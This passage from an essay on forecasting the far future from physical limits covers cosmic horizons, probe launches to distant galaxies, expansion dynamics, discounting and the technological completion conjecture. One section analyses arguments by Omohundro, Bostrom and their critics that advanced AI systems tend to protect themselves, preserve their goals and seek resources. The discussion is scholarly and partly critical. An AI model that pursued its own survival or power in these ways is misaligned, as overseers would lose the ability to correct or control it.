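where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. That is 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. Nothing else with the same surface area can hold more. If something did, a person could add matter to it until it collapsed into a black hole of that size, and the total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. A one-litre ball can therefore store at most 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, and only by being a black hole seven times as heavy as the Earth. For one kilogram of matter in a litre, Lloyd estimates 2 × 10³¹ bits. Doubling the width of a ball gives it eight times the volume but raises the storage limit only fourfold.

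The argument assumes that the second law applies to black holes, which nobody has tested directly. In this simple form, it also fails for very large regions of an expanding universe.

### How far anyone can reach

The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can visit. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t compared with its scale today. In a short time dt light travels a distance c dt, but space has stretched by a factor of a, so measured on today's map the light gains only c dt/a. Adding up all the gains from now on gives the furthest distance it can ever reach:

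r = c ∫ dt / a(t).

If the cosmological constant stays constant over time, the universe's scale factor, a(t), eventually grows exponentially, and the comoving distance that light covers each year shrinks so fast that the total is finite. Ord puts this total at 16.5 billion light years for light leaving us now. The region within that distance, which he calls the *affectable universe*, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe now.

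The region we can reach shrinks as we wait. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, but a delay of 50 million years would lose only about 1% of the galaxies we could reach now. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will still be reachable. Travel speed matters far more than how soon we leave. A traveller who can sustain only a tenth of the speed of light can go only a tenth as far in every direction, and so can reach only a thousandth of the volume.

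Ord says that even within the boundary, most of the matter may be useless. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies. But if somebody found a way to extract the energy of empty space, that energy would far exceed every other source, because its total grows as space expands.

The horizon is the most likely of these bounds to change. It depends on a number w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and a similar limit applies. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the sum used to calculate the horizon no longer converges, and light can eventually reach any galaxy. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears everything apart, including atoms. DESI's hints that dark energy changes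 over time therefore matter for the horizon, but not for E = mc². This makes a forecast that relies on 20 billion galaxies less certain than one that relies on the energy in a kilogram.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

To find out how close a real machine could come to an upper bound, somebody has to analyse a design for one. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, calls this *exploratory engineering*. *The Once & Future Nano King* (McCray, 2013) describes him as designing things that obey the laws of physics and chemistry but that people can't build yet. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that such designs lead to an understanding of what future factories could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

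Spaceflight is Drexler's model. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his account of engineers in the early twentieth century, who could not build a large spacecraft but understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They also had an equation from the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. A rocket with exhaust speed u that burns its way from mass m₀ down to mass m₁ gains a speed of

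Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁).

To reach orbit, a rocket needs enough fuel to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, including the speed it loses to air resistance and gravity. Good liquid fuels give an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket must weigh about 23 times as much at launch as it does when its fuel runs out. That leaves only 4% of its launch weight for tanks, engines and cargo, which is far too little. But if the rocket has three stages and drops each one when empty, each stage has to burn fuel equal to only about two-thirds of the rocket's weight at the time. An engineer could be confident from this calculation that orbital flight was possible, but could not have used it to predict that it would happen in 1957.

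Drexler's rules are meant to make such conclusions reliable without an experiment. He uses only known physics. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes his rule against any device that needs a material stronger than those we know or can describe with accepted physical models. Drexler also accepts inefficient designs when they are easier to analyse. For example, *Nanosystems* devotes a chapter to computers that work by sliding tiny rods back and forth. Electronic computers of that size would probably be much faster, but the behaviour of rods is easier to calculate. He leaves large safety margins, so that an error of a factor of two in some force or rate of friction doesn't change the conclusion. He claims only that a capability is possible and never predicts when it will arrive. In a passage reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*,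 he describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to what people will do at a particular time.

These rules support claims of the form "at least this much is possible". Later inventions can only raise this lower bound, because a working design stays available after somebody finds a better one. But the analysis starts with the finished machine and doesn't explain how to build it. An engineer who knew that a three-stage rocket would reach orbit still had to learn how to pump its fuel, steer it and fund it. The gap between design and construction is wider for molecular machines, since the tools for making the first ones might have to be molecular machines themselves. Drexler discusses how to build them in the last two of sixteen chapters, and chemists have disputed whether they would work at all.

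Phoenix, who supports Drexler, argues that a scientist who can't point to a specific error in the designs should say "I don't know" and let engineers try them. That seems a fair demand of critics, but the lack of a known error doesn't establish the lower bound, since fast black hole mining went nearly thirty years before anyone pointed to a specific error in it.

### "Eternity in six hours"

The most ambitious calculation of this kind estimates what a whole civilisation could do. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that people could launch probes to every galaxy within reach using one planet and a few hours of sunlight. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it looks, and they put off the question of why anyone would want to launch the probes.

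They begin by assuming that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. From these assumptions they conclude that artificial intelligence and machines that copy themselves are possible, and they expect both to be available within the next few millennia. The rest of the calculation depends on such machines.

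The power comes from a swarm of thin mirrors and heat engines that orbit the Sun and are built from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is what the Sun radiates in 79 minutes. Both figures are based on physical law and astronomers' measurements.

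The schedule rests on a rough design. The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power throws rock off Mercury, which takes nine million joules per kilogram. Five years later, half of the rock has become new collectors, which beam their power back to the planet. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre lifts about 33 kilograms per second. In five years that comes to five million tonnes, enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of such growth would enclose the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four.

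The pace in those last four years looks too fast. If only a hundredth of the lifting energy ended up as heat in the planet, Mercury's surface would have to be above 2,000 kelvin to radiate it away, hot enough to melt iron and most of the mining equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core but don't work it out. Spreading the job over several centuries would solve the heat problem, a negligible delay on a cosmic timescale. So the 31-year estimate is fragile, but the conclusion that people could dismantle the planet doesn't depend on it.

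Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds whatever comes next. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They point out that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a large factory that makes more acorns. This is an argument from analogy, and acorns grow in soil, which asteroids lack. Their alternative figure of 500 tonnes is better supported, because it comes from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. His machine would take 500 years to copy itself.

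**Launching.** A fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils, would accelerate the probes so that they need no fuel to speed up. According to relativity, a 35-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launcher wastes an equal amount. They leave most of the launcher's design unspecified. Even at ten thousand times the Earth's gravity, a row of coils would have to be nearly as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to bring a probe to that speed. They list lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid building such a long launcher.

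**Slowing down.** A probe has to stop when it arrives, and it must carry the means to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg use a rocket, for which the relativistic version of Tsiolkovsky's equation is

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)].

For a rocket powered by nuclear fission they put the exhaust speed u at 4% of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a probe of 31 tonnes, a million times heavier than its cargo. Fusion and antimatter give faster exhaust and allow higher speeds. They round the masses up and get these results:

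| Launch speed | Braking | Mass of probe | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light | fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 99% of light | no rocket | 1 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

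The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into power and that all of this power goes to the launches. The fusion case takes longest, at the six hours mentioned in the title. The probes with no rocket rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. With a 500-tonne replicator instead of a 30-gram one, the four times range from about 750 to 11,400 years.

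Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion partly because they include only bright ones. Their probes also coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. By Ord's rule, a probe that left at half the speed of light and maintained that speed by stopping to relaunch along the way would reach about 8 billion light years instead of 4 billion.

Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points, both involving exponentials. One is the efficiency of the rockets. They assume that the fission engine releases 90% of the energy theoretically available, but the reactor designs they cite reach somewhat over 50%. At 50%, the 31-tonne probe would have to weigh about 3,500 tonnes, and collecting the energy would take two days instead of half an hour. They also assume that the engine consumes its own structure as fuel until only the 30-gram cargo remains, but a chain reaction in uranium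 needs far more than 30 grams of it. The much heavier Freitas replicator would avoid that problem but would require about 940 years of sunlight.

The other weak point is dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. For one probe to arrive, the builders must launch about

R = exp(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies this gives 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as much dust, R would be about 700 trillion. A wider probe has the same effect as more dust, and they assume a cross-section of only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe that thin, even in solid uranium, would be a needle 18 kilometres long. Shields might make a wider probe workable, but they mention shields only as a possibility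 and leave them out of the calculation.

The energy budget rests on physical law, and even a hundredfold mistake in it would only turn half an hour of sunlight into two days. The case for the probe is much less secure, because all its parts must work after a journey of billions of years that nobody can test in advance. If ten parts each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only 35%. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most parts have substitutes. If each of the ten had an independent backup just as good, the chance would rise to 90%. But the backups wouldn't be independent if one overlooked fact, such as a limit on how long any machine can last, ruled out all of them.

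### Sandberg's map of the limits

In *Grand Futures*, Sandberg has been extending this kind of calculation to almost everything a civilisation might attempt. He told 80,000 Hours that he began the book in November 2016. Friends persuaded him to drop the first third, which was about solving all the world's present problems, but the draft was still 1,400 pages long at the time of the interview.

In the book, Sandberg asks how rich a civilisation could become, how sustainably it could live on Earth, how far it could settle, and how much energy and computation it could get. He would like science-fiction writers to be able to look up a wormhole's performance in one of the book's tables. He also wants to know the limits because some resources are running out. Most of the universe's deuterium, for example, formed in the Big Bang, and stars are using it up. Over about 10²⁰ years, close encounters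 between stars will fling many of them out of the galaxy and drop others into its central black hole, unless someone redirects them. Anyone who cares about these losses would need to know how long they have, and which agreements they must make before their settlements drift too far apart to communicate.

A very modest future and a settled galaxy are both well within the physical limits. Sandberg calculated that if people became software, solar panels on part of the Sahara could run all of humanity indefinitely. He thinks it slightly unlikely that everyone would stay there, because somebody would eventually want to see the rest of the universe. That is a guess about what people would want, and he says himself that we don't know what goals future people will have.

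## What agents are assumed to want

The second premise of the physics-permits-it argument is that some lasting, capable agent wants X. This premise seems impossible to support if Sandberg is right that we don't know what goals future people will have. But some writers think we can predict what agents will do without knowing their goals, either because some things are useful for almost any goal or because the agents who matter most will be those who expanded or planned furthest ahead. Others try to forecast future values directly.

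### Means to almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) extended the idea to intelligent agents in general in *The Superintelligent Will*. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A *convergent instrumental goal* is something that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these goals.

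Of the things agents are assumed to want, resources matter most for the far future. A civilisation that wants to make art and one that wants to calculate digits of π both need energy and matter. Bostrom thinks that even a superintelligence that had no rivals and cared only about its home planet would want the resources of other stars. It could use them to run computers that work out how to manage the planet better, and to build defences around it. Reaching other stars would also take few resources, because the superintelligence would have to build only one self-copying probe. He therefore expects settlement to spread in a sphere until the expansion of space puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

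In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. What counts as a downside of expansion depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who replies that expansion has few downsides for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its desires. Bostrom's planet-lover, for example, might see a colony at the next star as the most likely future threat to its planet.

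Agents also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that most people seek some money or power, but very few want to control the world. A forecaster who predicts that agents will acquire a galaxy's worth of resources therefore has to show that they will want those resources more than whatever they must give up to get them.

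Gallow tested Bostrom's inference mathematically by imagining an agent with random desires. Each possible outcome gets a score for how much the agent wants it, and the scores are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. In a single choice between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But in a series of choices, it can be more likely to choose one act than another. Suppose ten prizes appear one per day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. The chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so it will wait on the first day with a probability of 90%.

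Gallow found that random agents tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and prefer acts that allow more choices later, but have no general tendency to gather resources or stay alive. For example, a random agent will probably play a round of Russian roulette if surviving it brings another choice and declining to play ends the game.

The preference for later choices seems to help Bostrom more than Gallow allows, because stored energy is mainly useful for keeping choices open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence along these lines. Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position also improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra energy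 comes close to doing this, though Tarsney admits that real options nearly always close off some possibilities.

It may be unclear which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome will choose A, while one that cares only about achieving one outcome will choose B. Tarsney shows that no ranking of positions by power can predict all such choices unless we know something about the agent's goals. Similarly, a civilisation that mainly fears disaster may use its energy for defence, while one with a single great ambition may use it for expansion.

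Bostrom's argument is weakest for goals that are easy to satisfy. He considers an AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips, and argues that it might still gather resources forever to keep checking that it had succeeded. This holds only if nothing else it could do has a higher expected value. Suppose the AI is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each check cuts its remaining doubt by a factor of ten. After ten checks the doubt is one in a trillion, so another check is worth less than a trillionth of the original goal. If the AI wants anything else even slightly, or if checking has any downside, it will soon stop. People who wanted a comfortable life on one planet would surely stop much earlier.

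An agent that wants a galaxy must keep wanting it long enough to get it. Bostrom thinks agents will usually protect their final goals, since an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its present ones, and Gallow calls this the most plausible item on his list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes it, arguing that an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. If this is right, instrumental rationality alone doesn't ensure that agents keep their goals for as long as the premise requires. A forecaster would need some other reason to expect the same goals a million years later, such as a way to lock them in.

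### The minority that expands

Perhaps most agents will be content with little. This may not matter if a few are not. Suppose that people own 100 star systems. The owners of 99 of them stay at home, while the owners of one keep doubling their holdings by settling unclaimed systems. After n doublings the expanders' share of everything owned is

2ⁿ / (99 + 2ⁿ).

They hold most of it after seven doublings, although nobody at home has lost a star.

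A rule against expansion would keep the expanders' share at 1% only if somebody enforced it on everyone. The last column of this table shows what happens if the rule fails to stop one expander in a thousand.

| Doublings | Expanders' share with no rule | Share of those who evade the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% |
| 17 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 91% |

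A rule that is 99.9% effective therefore delays the takeover by only ten doublings. Real expansion would eventually be slower than repeated doubling, because nobody can travel faster than light and the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. But the final shares could be even more lopsided. If the expanders took the rest of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts and everyone else stayed in the Milky Way, those who stayed would hold about one galaxy in 20 billion.

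The economist Robin Hanson has developed this kind of argument in most detail. In *The Great Filter*, he suggests that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models how the winners would behave. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch probes towards further stars. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star and that the process has gone on for a very long time. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier are those whose behaviour keeps them there.

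As a result, an average of only one of the probes launched from each frontier star founds a new colony. If two regularly succeeded, some colonists could leave earlier with fewer resources, lose more probes and still pull ahead. Others would have to copy them or fall behind. This would continue until nobody at the frontier could go faster without dying out.

Bostrom's superintelligence, which wants resources because they are useful, would use nearly everything within its sphere, whereas Hanson's colonists would take only what supports rapid growth and then leave. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for them. This argument therefore gives less support than one might expect to the prediction that descendants will build swarms of solar collectors around the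 stars.

The argument also needs many generations, because each one gives the faster colonists another chance to get ahead. *Space races* objects that there may be very few. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies, so whoever launched the first wave might decide what most of those galaxies were used for. Selection might even work against growth. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought civilisations would survive only if they replaced material growth with other goals. For that to happen, every expanding group would have to fail, since one success would start the process in the table.

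Selection also acts on what settlers do, whatever their reasons. People who care only about art could expand as fast as possible for a billion years and make art afterwards. Hanson would presumably reply that colonists who fall behind keep their frontier ancestors' values and so hurry to catch up. In 1998, the programmer Wei Dai asked him on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of a settled region, leaving the interior fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to build a model to find out.

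Hanson (2008) accepts that coordination could prevent all this, since which colonists prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In a 2003 mailing-list post, he argued that nothing "short of a unified control over the universe" could take over from evolution in the long run. Bostrom calls such control a *singleton*, a world order with one highest decision-maker that can solve its internal coordination problems. A singleton that banned settling distant stars would need to catch every fugitive or reach those stars first, so even a civilisation that wanted to leave the universe alone might have to send machines across it.

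### Who would start a million-year project?

Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At a rate of r per year, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. At 1% per year, a project that pays off in a million years is worth starting only if the payoff is 10⁴³²¹ times the cost. There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no payoff could be large enough. A rate of 0.01% still requires a payoff 10⁴³ times the cost. At one part in a million per year, the payoff needs to be only 2.7 times the cost. It seems to follow that whoever starts such projects must be extraordinarily patient, and that the distant future will belong to patient agents.

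Bostrom argues in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that discounting wouldn't stop expansion, because an agent that discounts the resources it might gain 100 million years from now also discounts the resources it would spend on launching a probe then. This is correct, but the wait between launching a probe and benefiting from it still matters. At half the speed of light, a journey of five light years to a neighbouring star takes ten years, and a discount rate of 1% a year reduces the value of arriving by only about a tenth. An agent with that rate could settle the whole Milky Way in short steps, if it values what its settlers gain. But it would never set out for the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away, because the trip would take five million years.

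Impatience therefore rules out far fewer projects than it seems to. Impatient agents may start a project that achieves its goal only at the end if the work rewards them sooner. Many people who began medieval cathedrals knew they wouldn't live to see them finished, but the work gave them wages, prestige and a hope of heaven in the meantime. A civilisation might send probes to Andromeda for similar reasons.

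Selection could also produce patience. In Hanson's model, colonists near the frontier have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep pace with the frontier. They value a landing there in a million years as much as one today, because lineages that neglected their later descendants would have fallen behind. But they are very impatient about anything that would make them fall behind, so they would skip a project that took a million years at a single star.

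A patient agent may also have no reason to begin soon. It would lose only about 1% of the reachable galaxies by waiting 50 million years, so it could spend that time deciding whether to go. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that future people might want contracts to be woken a billion years from now, or much later still, when the universe suits them better. They would have to trust somebody to honour the contract. Even a perfectly patient agent has to allow for the chance that it won't survive to benefit. If it has a 0.01% chance of being destroyed each year, it should discount any benefit that depends on its survival at almost exactly 0.01% a year. It might spend its first million years reducing that risk instead of expanding.

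### Forecasting values directly

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), proposes that researchers study the future of values as systematically as they study the future of technology. (Axiology is the study of what is good or valuable.) Noting that human values vary across times and places, he asks whether our descendants' values will differ greatly from ours. He suggests methods for studying this and maps a range of values that people may come to hold over the coming decades.

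Other researchers have tried to refine his proposal. Buhler (2023), in *Predicting what future people value*, suggests looking for things that predict values and studying how values have changed. He rejects both the assumption that future values will resemble ours and the assumption that nobody can predict them. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, argues that the research should compare different value systems and focus on where they disagree. This seems especially useful for forecasting, since one value system rarely determines every outcome.

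A method that works for a few decades may be worthless for a million years. The problem is worse if, as Sandberg speculates, new kinds of value have appeared in steps. Fish, for example, may have had pleasure and pain hundreds of millions of years before any creature had a sense of justice. There could be further steps that our brains can't grasp, and the next might matter more than all the previous ones together. In that case, he says, we are like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the highest value. Historical data would then be little help in predicting the next kind of value, because nobody has yet been able to hold it.

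William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, asks whether people will come to want what is actually good. In *Better Futures* (2025), he gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one if it does. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 2% of the best feasible future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%. He says that these numbers are close to his own views. If they are about right, we have little reason to expect a wonderful future just because it is possible and almost everyone would welcome it.

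MacAskill's argument depends on two claims, which he defends with Fin Moorhouse. The first is that very good futures are a narrow target, because a society can be excellent in most respects and still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake. The second is that people probably won't aim at that target accurately. The argument needs both claims because people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people tried to build them.

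*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether people might all come to agree on what is good and act on it. If there are objective moral truths, they may be too alien to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same highly specific ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people pursuing their own interests are unlikely to produce a near-best future by accident. They find it more plausible that a minority who care about what is good could bring one about by bargaining with everyone else.

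Such bargains can work because people value different things. Suppose most people care mainly about their own galaxy, while a minority wants to fill distant galaxies with happy lives. The minority could give up its share of the Milky Way in return for the distant galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. A forecaster who knew only what the majority wanted would miss most of what happens. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the same bargaining makes threats possible. One group could threaten to create something another group hates unless that group gives in. If it carried out the threat, the universe would contain something neither group wanted for its own sake.

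### When many agents want different things

Knowing exactly what every agent wants isn't enough to predict what will happen. Suppose two civilisations lie on either side of 100 unclaimed galaxies. If both expand slowly, they get 50 galaxies each. If only one rushes, it gets 70 galaxies' worth of resources, the other gets 10, and 20 are wasted. If both rush, each gets 30 and 40 are wasted. Whatever its neighbour does, each civilisation does better by rushing (70 rather than 50, or 30 rather than 10). So both rush and get 30, though both would have preferred 50. A forecaster who reasoned that galaxies are valuable and that nobody wants to waste them would wrongly predict that both expand slowly.

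The civilisations could avoid this with an enforceable agreement. But they might be millions of light years apart, in which case neither would learn that the other had broken the agreement until millions of years later.

Conflict isn't inevitable, because agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who would each give way if anybody asked for something else. Each of them has complete power over the toppings, and they all get what they want. Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world of many agents, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life. Bostrom accepts a similar limit, saying that the presence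 of other powerful agents complicates the case for gathering resources in ways that we don't fully understand.

A singleton's desires shape outcomes much more directly, because nobody can stop it from doing what it wants within the limits of its abilities. But it lacks some of the motives that rivals have, such as winning an arms race. According to Bostrom, it might decide not to develop a technology because it has no use for the technology, discounts the future too heavily, has values that forbid it or has promised not to. A world government might also avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier. These could include self-copying probes, since settlers in another galaxy would be hard to govern.

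Distance also makes it hard for a singleton to remain one. In Sandberg's example, one side of an intergalactic civilisation might make a deal with aliens, and the other side wouldn't hear of it for a billion years. By then, the other side might have made a different deal with the same aliens.

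## From possible and wanted to actual

Even if X is possible and some capable agent wants it, the physics-permits-it argument still has to show that X will probably happen. Part of the gap is between what someone could do and what someone will be able to do, and Bostrom has proposed a principle that would close that part.

### The technological completion conjecture

His *technological completion conjecture* is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". It is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, rather than particular machines, so it could be true even if nobody ever built most of the possible kinds of aeroplane.

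Bostrom pictures all these capabilities as a large but finite box, and research as sand that people pour into it. Where they pour decides which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Sand slides off high piles into the gaps, and he thinks work in one field similarly produces instruments and knowledge that make a neglected field easier, until even a tiny effort there succeeds. For example, eye surgeons now use lasers, though the physicists who built the first ones weren't trying to operate on eyes.

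Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. First, a capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that nobody would ever reach it. Decoding the radiation from a black hole before it evaporates may be an example. Second, a capability might depend on one technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other areas. This requires that no other technology provides the same capability.

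Someone could also accept the conjecture and think research will stop before the box is full, because of a catastrophe or because people decide they have enough.

Even if people developed every possible technology, we couldn't infer from that how they would use it. Bostrom says this may depend on laws, customs, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose one world develops a vaccine against an engineered virus before anyone can make the virus, and another develops the virus first. Both worlds end up with the same two capabilities, but half the people in the second may be dead.

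### What "enough time" can do

The simplest argument that an event will eventually happen assumes that it has the same chance every year, as vacuum decay does. For an event with a 1% chance each year, the probability that it has happened is 63% after a century and 99.996% after 1,000 years.

The result is very different if the annual chance falls over time. Suppose it is 0.1% for the first century and halves every century after that. The probability that X happens is then 9.5% in the first century and 13.9% in the first two. It never exceeds about 18%, however long we wait, and more than half of that comes from the first century.

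As long as each year's chance is small, there is a general rule. Add up the chances for all the years, and call the total H. The probability that X ever happens is about

1 − e^(−H).

The probability that X happens approaches certainty only if H, the yearly chance of X added up over time, grows without limit. H can do this even if the yearly chance shrinks. If the chance starts at 1% and falls to half of that after 100 years, a third after 200 and a quarter after 300, X has a 91% probability of happening within 1,000 years and will almost certainly happen eventually. But if the chance falls faster, to a quarter after 100 years, a ninth after 200 and a sixteenth after 300, X has only a 63% probability of ever happening. A forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly the chance declines, which is very hard to tell from a few centuries of history.

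It might decline for many reasons. Researchers usually try the most promising approaches first. People may lose interest, and the resources that X needs may run out, as free energy does in Brown's story.

The forecaster may also think the chance could be zero. If she thinks there is a 30% probability that X is too hard ever to achieve, no amount of time can raise her forecast above 70%. Failed attempts should lower it. Suppose that X, if achievable, has a 1% chance of success each year. After 500 years of failure, she should be more than 98% sure that X can't be achieved.

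Finally, something else may happen first. Let h be the yearly rate at which X tends to happen, and q the rate of some rival outcome that would rule X out permanently. In any short period the chances of the two are in the ratio h to q, so X comes first with probability

h / (h + q).

Suppose the chance of settling other galaxies is 0.1% a year, and the combined chance of extinction or a permanent ban on settlement is 0.4% a year. One of the three has a 99% chance of happening within 1,000 years. But settlement comes first in only 20% of cases, and waiting another million years doesn't help, because in the other 80% extinction or the ban has permanently prevented it. Enough time makes an outcome likely only if its yearly chance doesn't fade too quickly and nothing is likely to irreversibly prevent it first.

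### Technologies that people held back

Bostrom's conjecture would fail if people permanently declined to develop an important technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects relevant cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for situations in which somebody might have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

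AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the value at stake in these cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

The largest sum is for geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. According to its table, the idea dates from 1974, but a taboo among scientists lasted until 2006. No country has yet used geoengineering on a large scale. For nuclear power, the table lists events such as the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay in California, a referendum in Italy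 and Germany's decision to close its reactors. AI Impacts also lists fracking and genetically modified crops in some countries, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a reservoir and putting out fires at gas wells, before it stopped.

These cases show that something can be possible and profitable and still not happen for several decades. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, because in most of them people had already obtained the capability and declined to use it, as with nuclear reactors in Germany. Geoengineering comes closest to an exception, since the taboo discouraged the research itself.

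A defender of the argument from physical possibility could reply that these societies didn't really want the technology once they had weighed its risks. That preserves the premise about desire but makes it much harder to establish, because nobody can infer what a society will want after considering everything from how valuable the technology would be. A forecaster in 1960 who calculated what nuclear power would be worth to Italy would have concluded that Italians would want it, but in 1987 they voted against it.

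The defender could also point out that most of this restraint was local. Italy closed its reactors while France built dozens. A forecast that someone will do X fails only if everyone refuses. If 100 countries decide independently, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing X, the chance that at least one does it is 9.5% a year.

This table shows how long a ban would last if it had the same chance of failing every year, to help judge whether decades of restraint tell us anything about whether restraint could last for millennia.

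| Chance of failure per year | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | practically never |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | practically never |
| 0.0001% | 99.995% | 99.9% | 37% |

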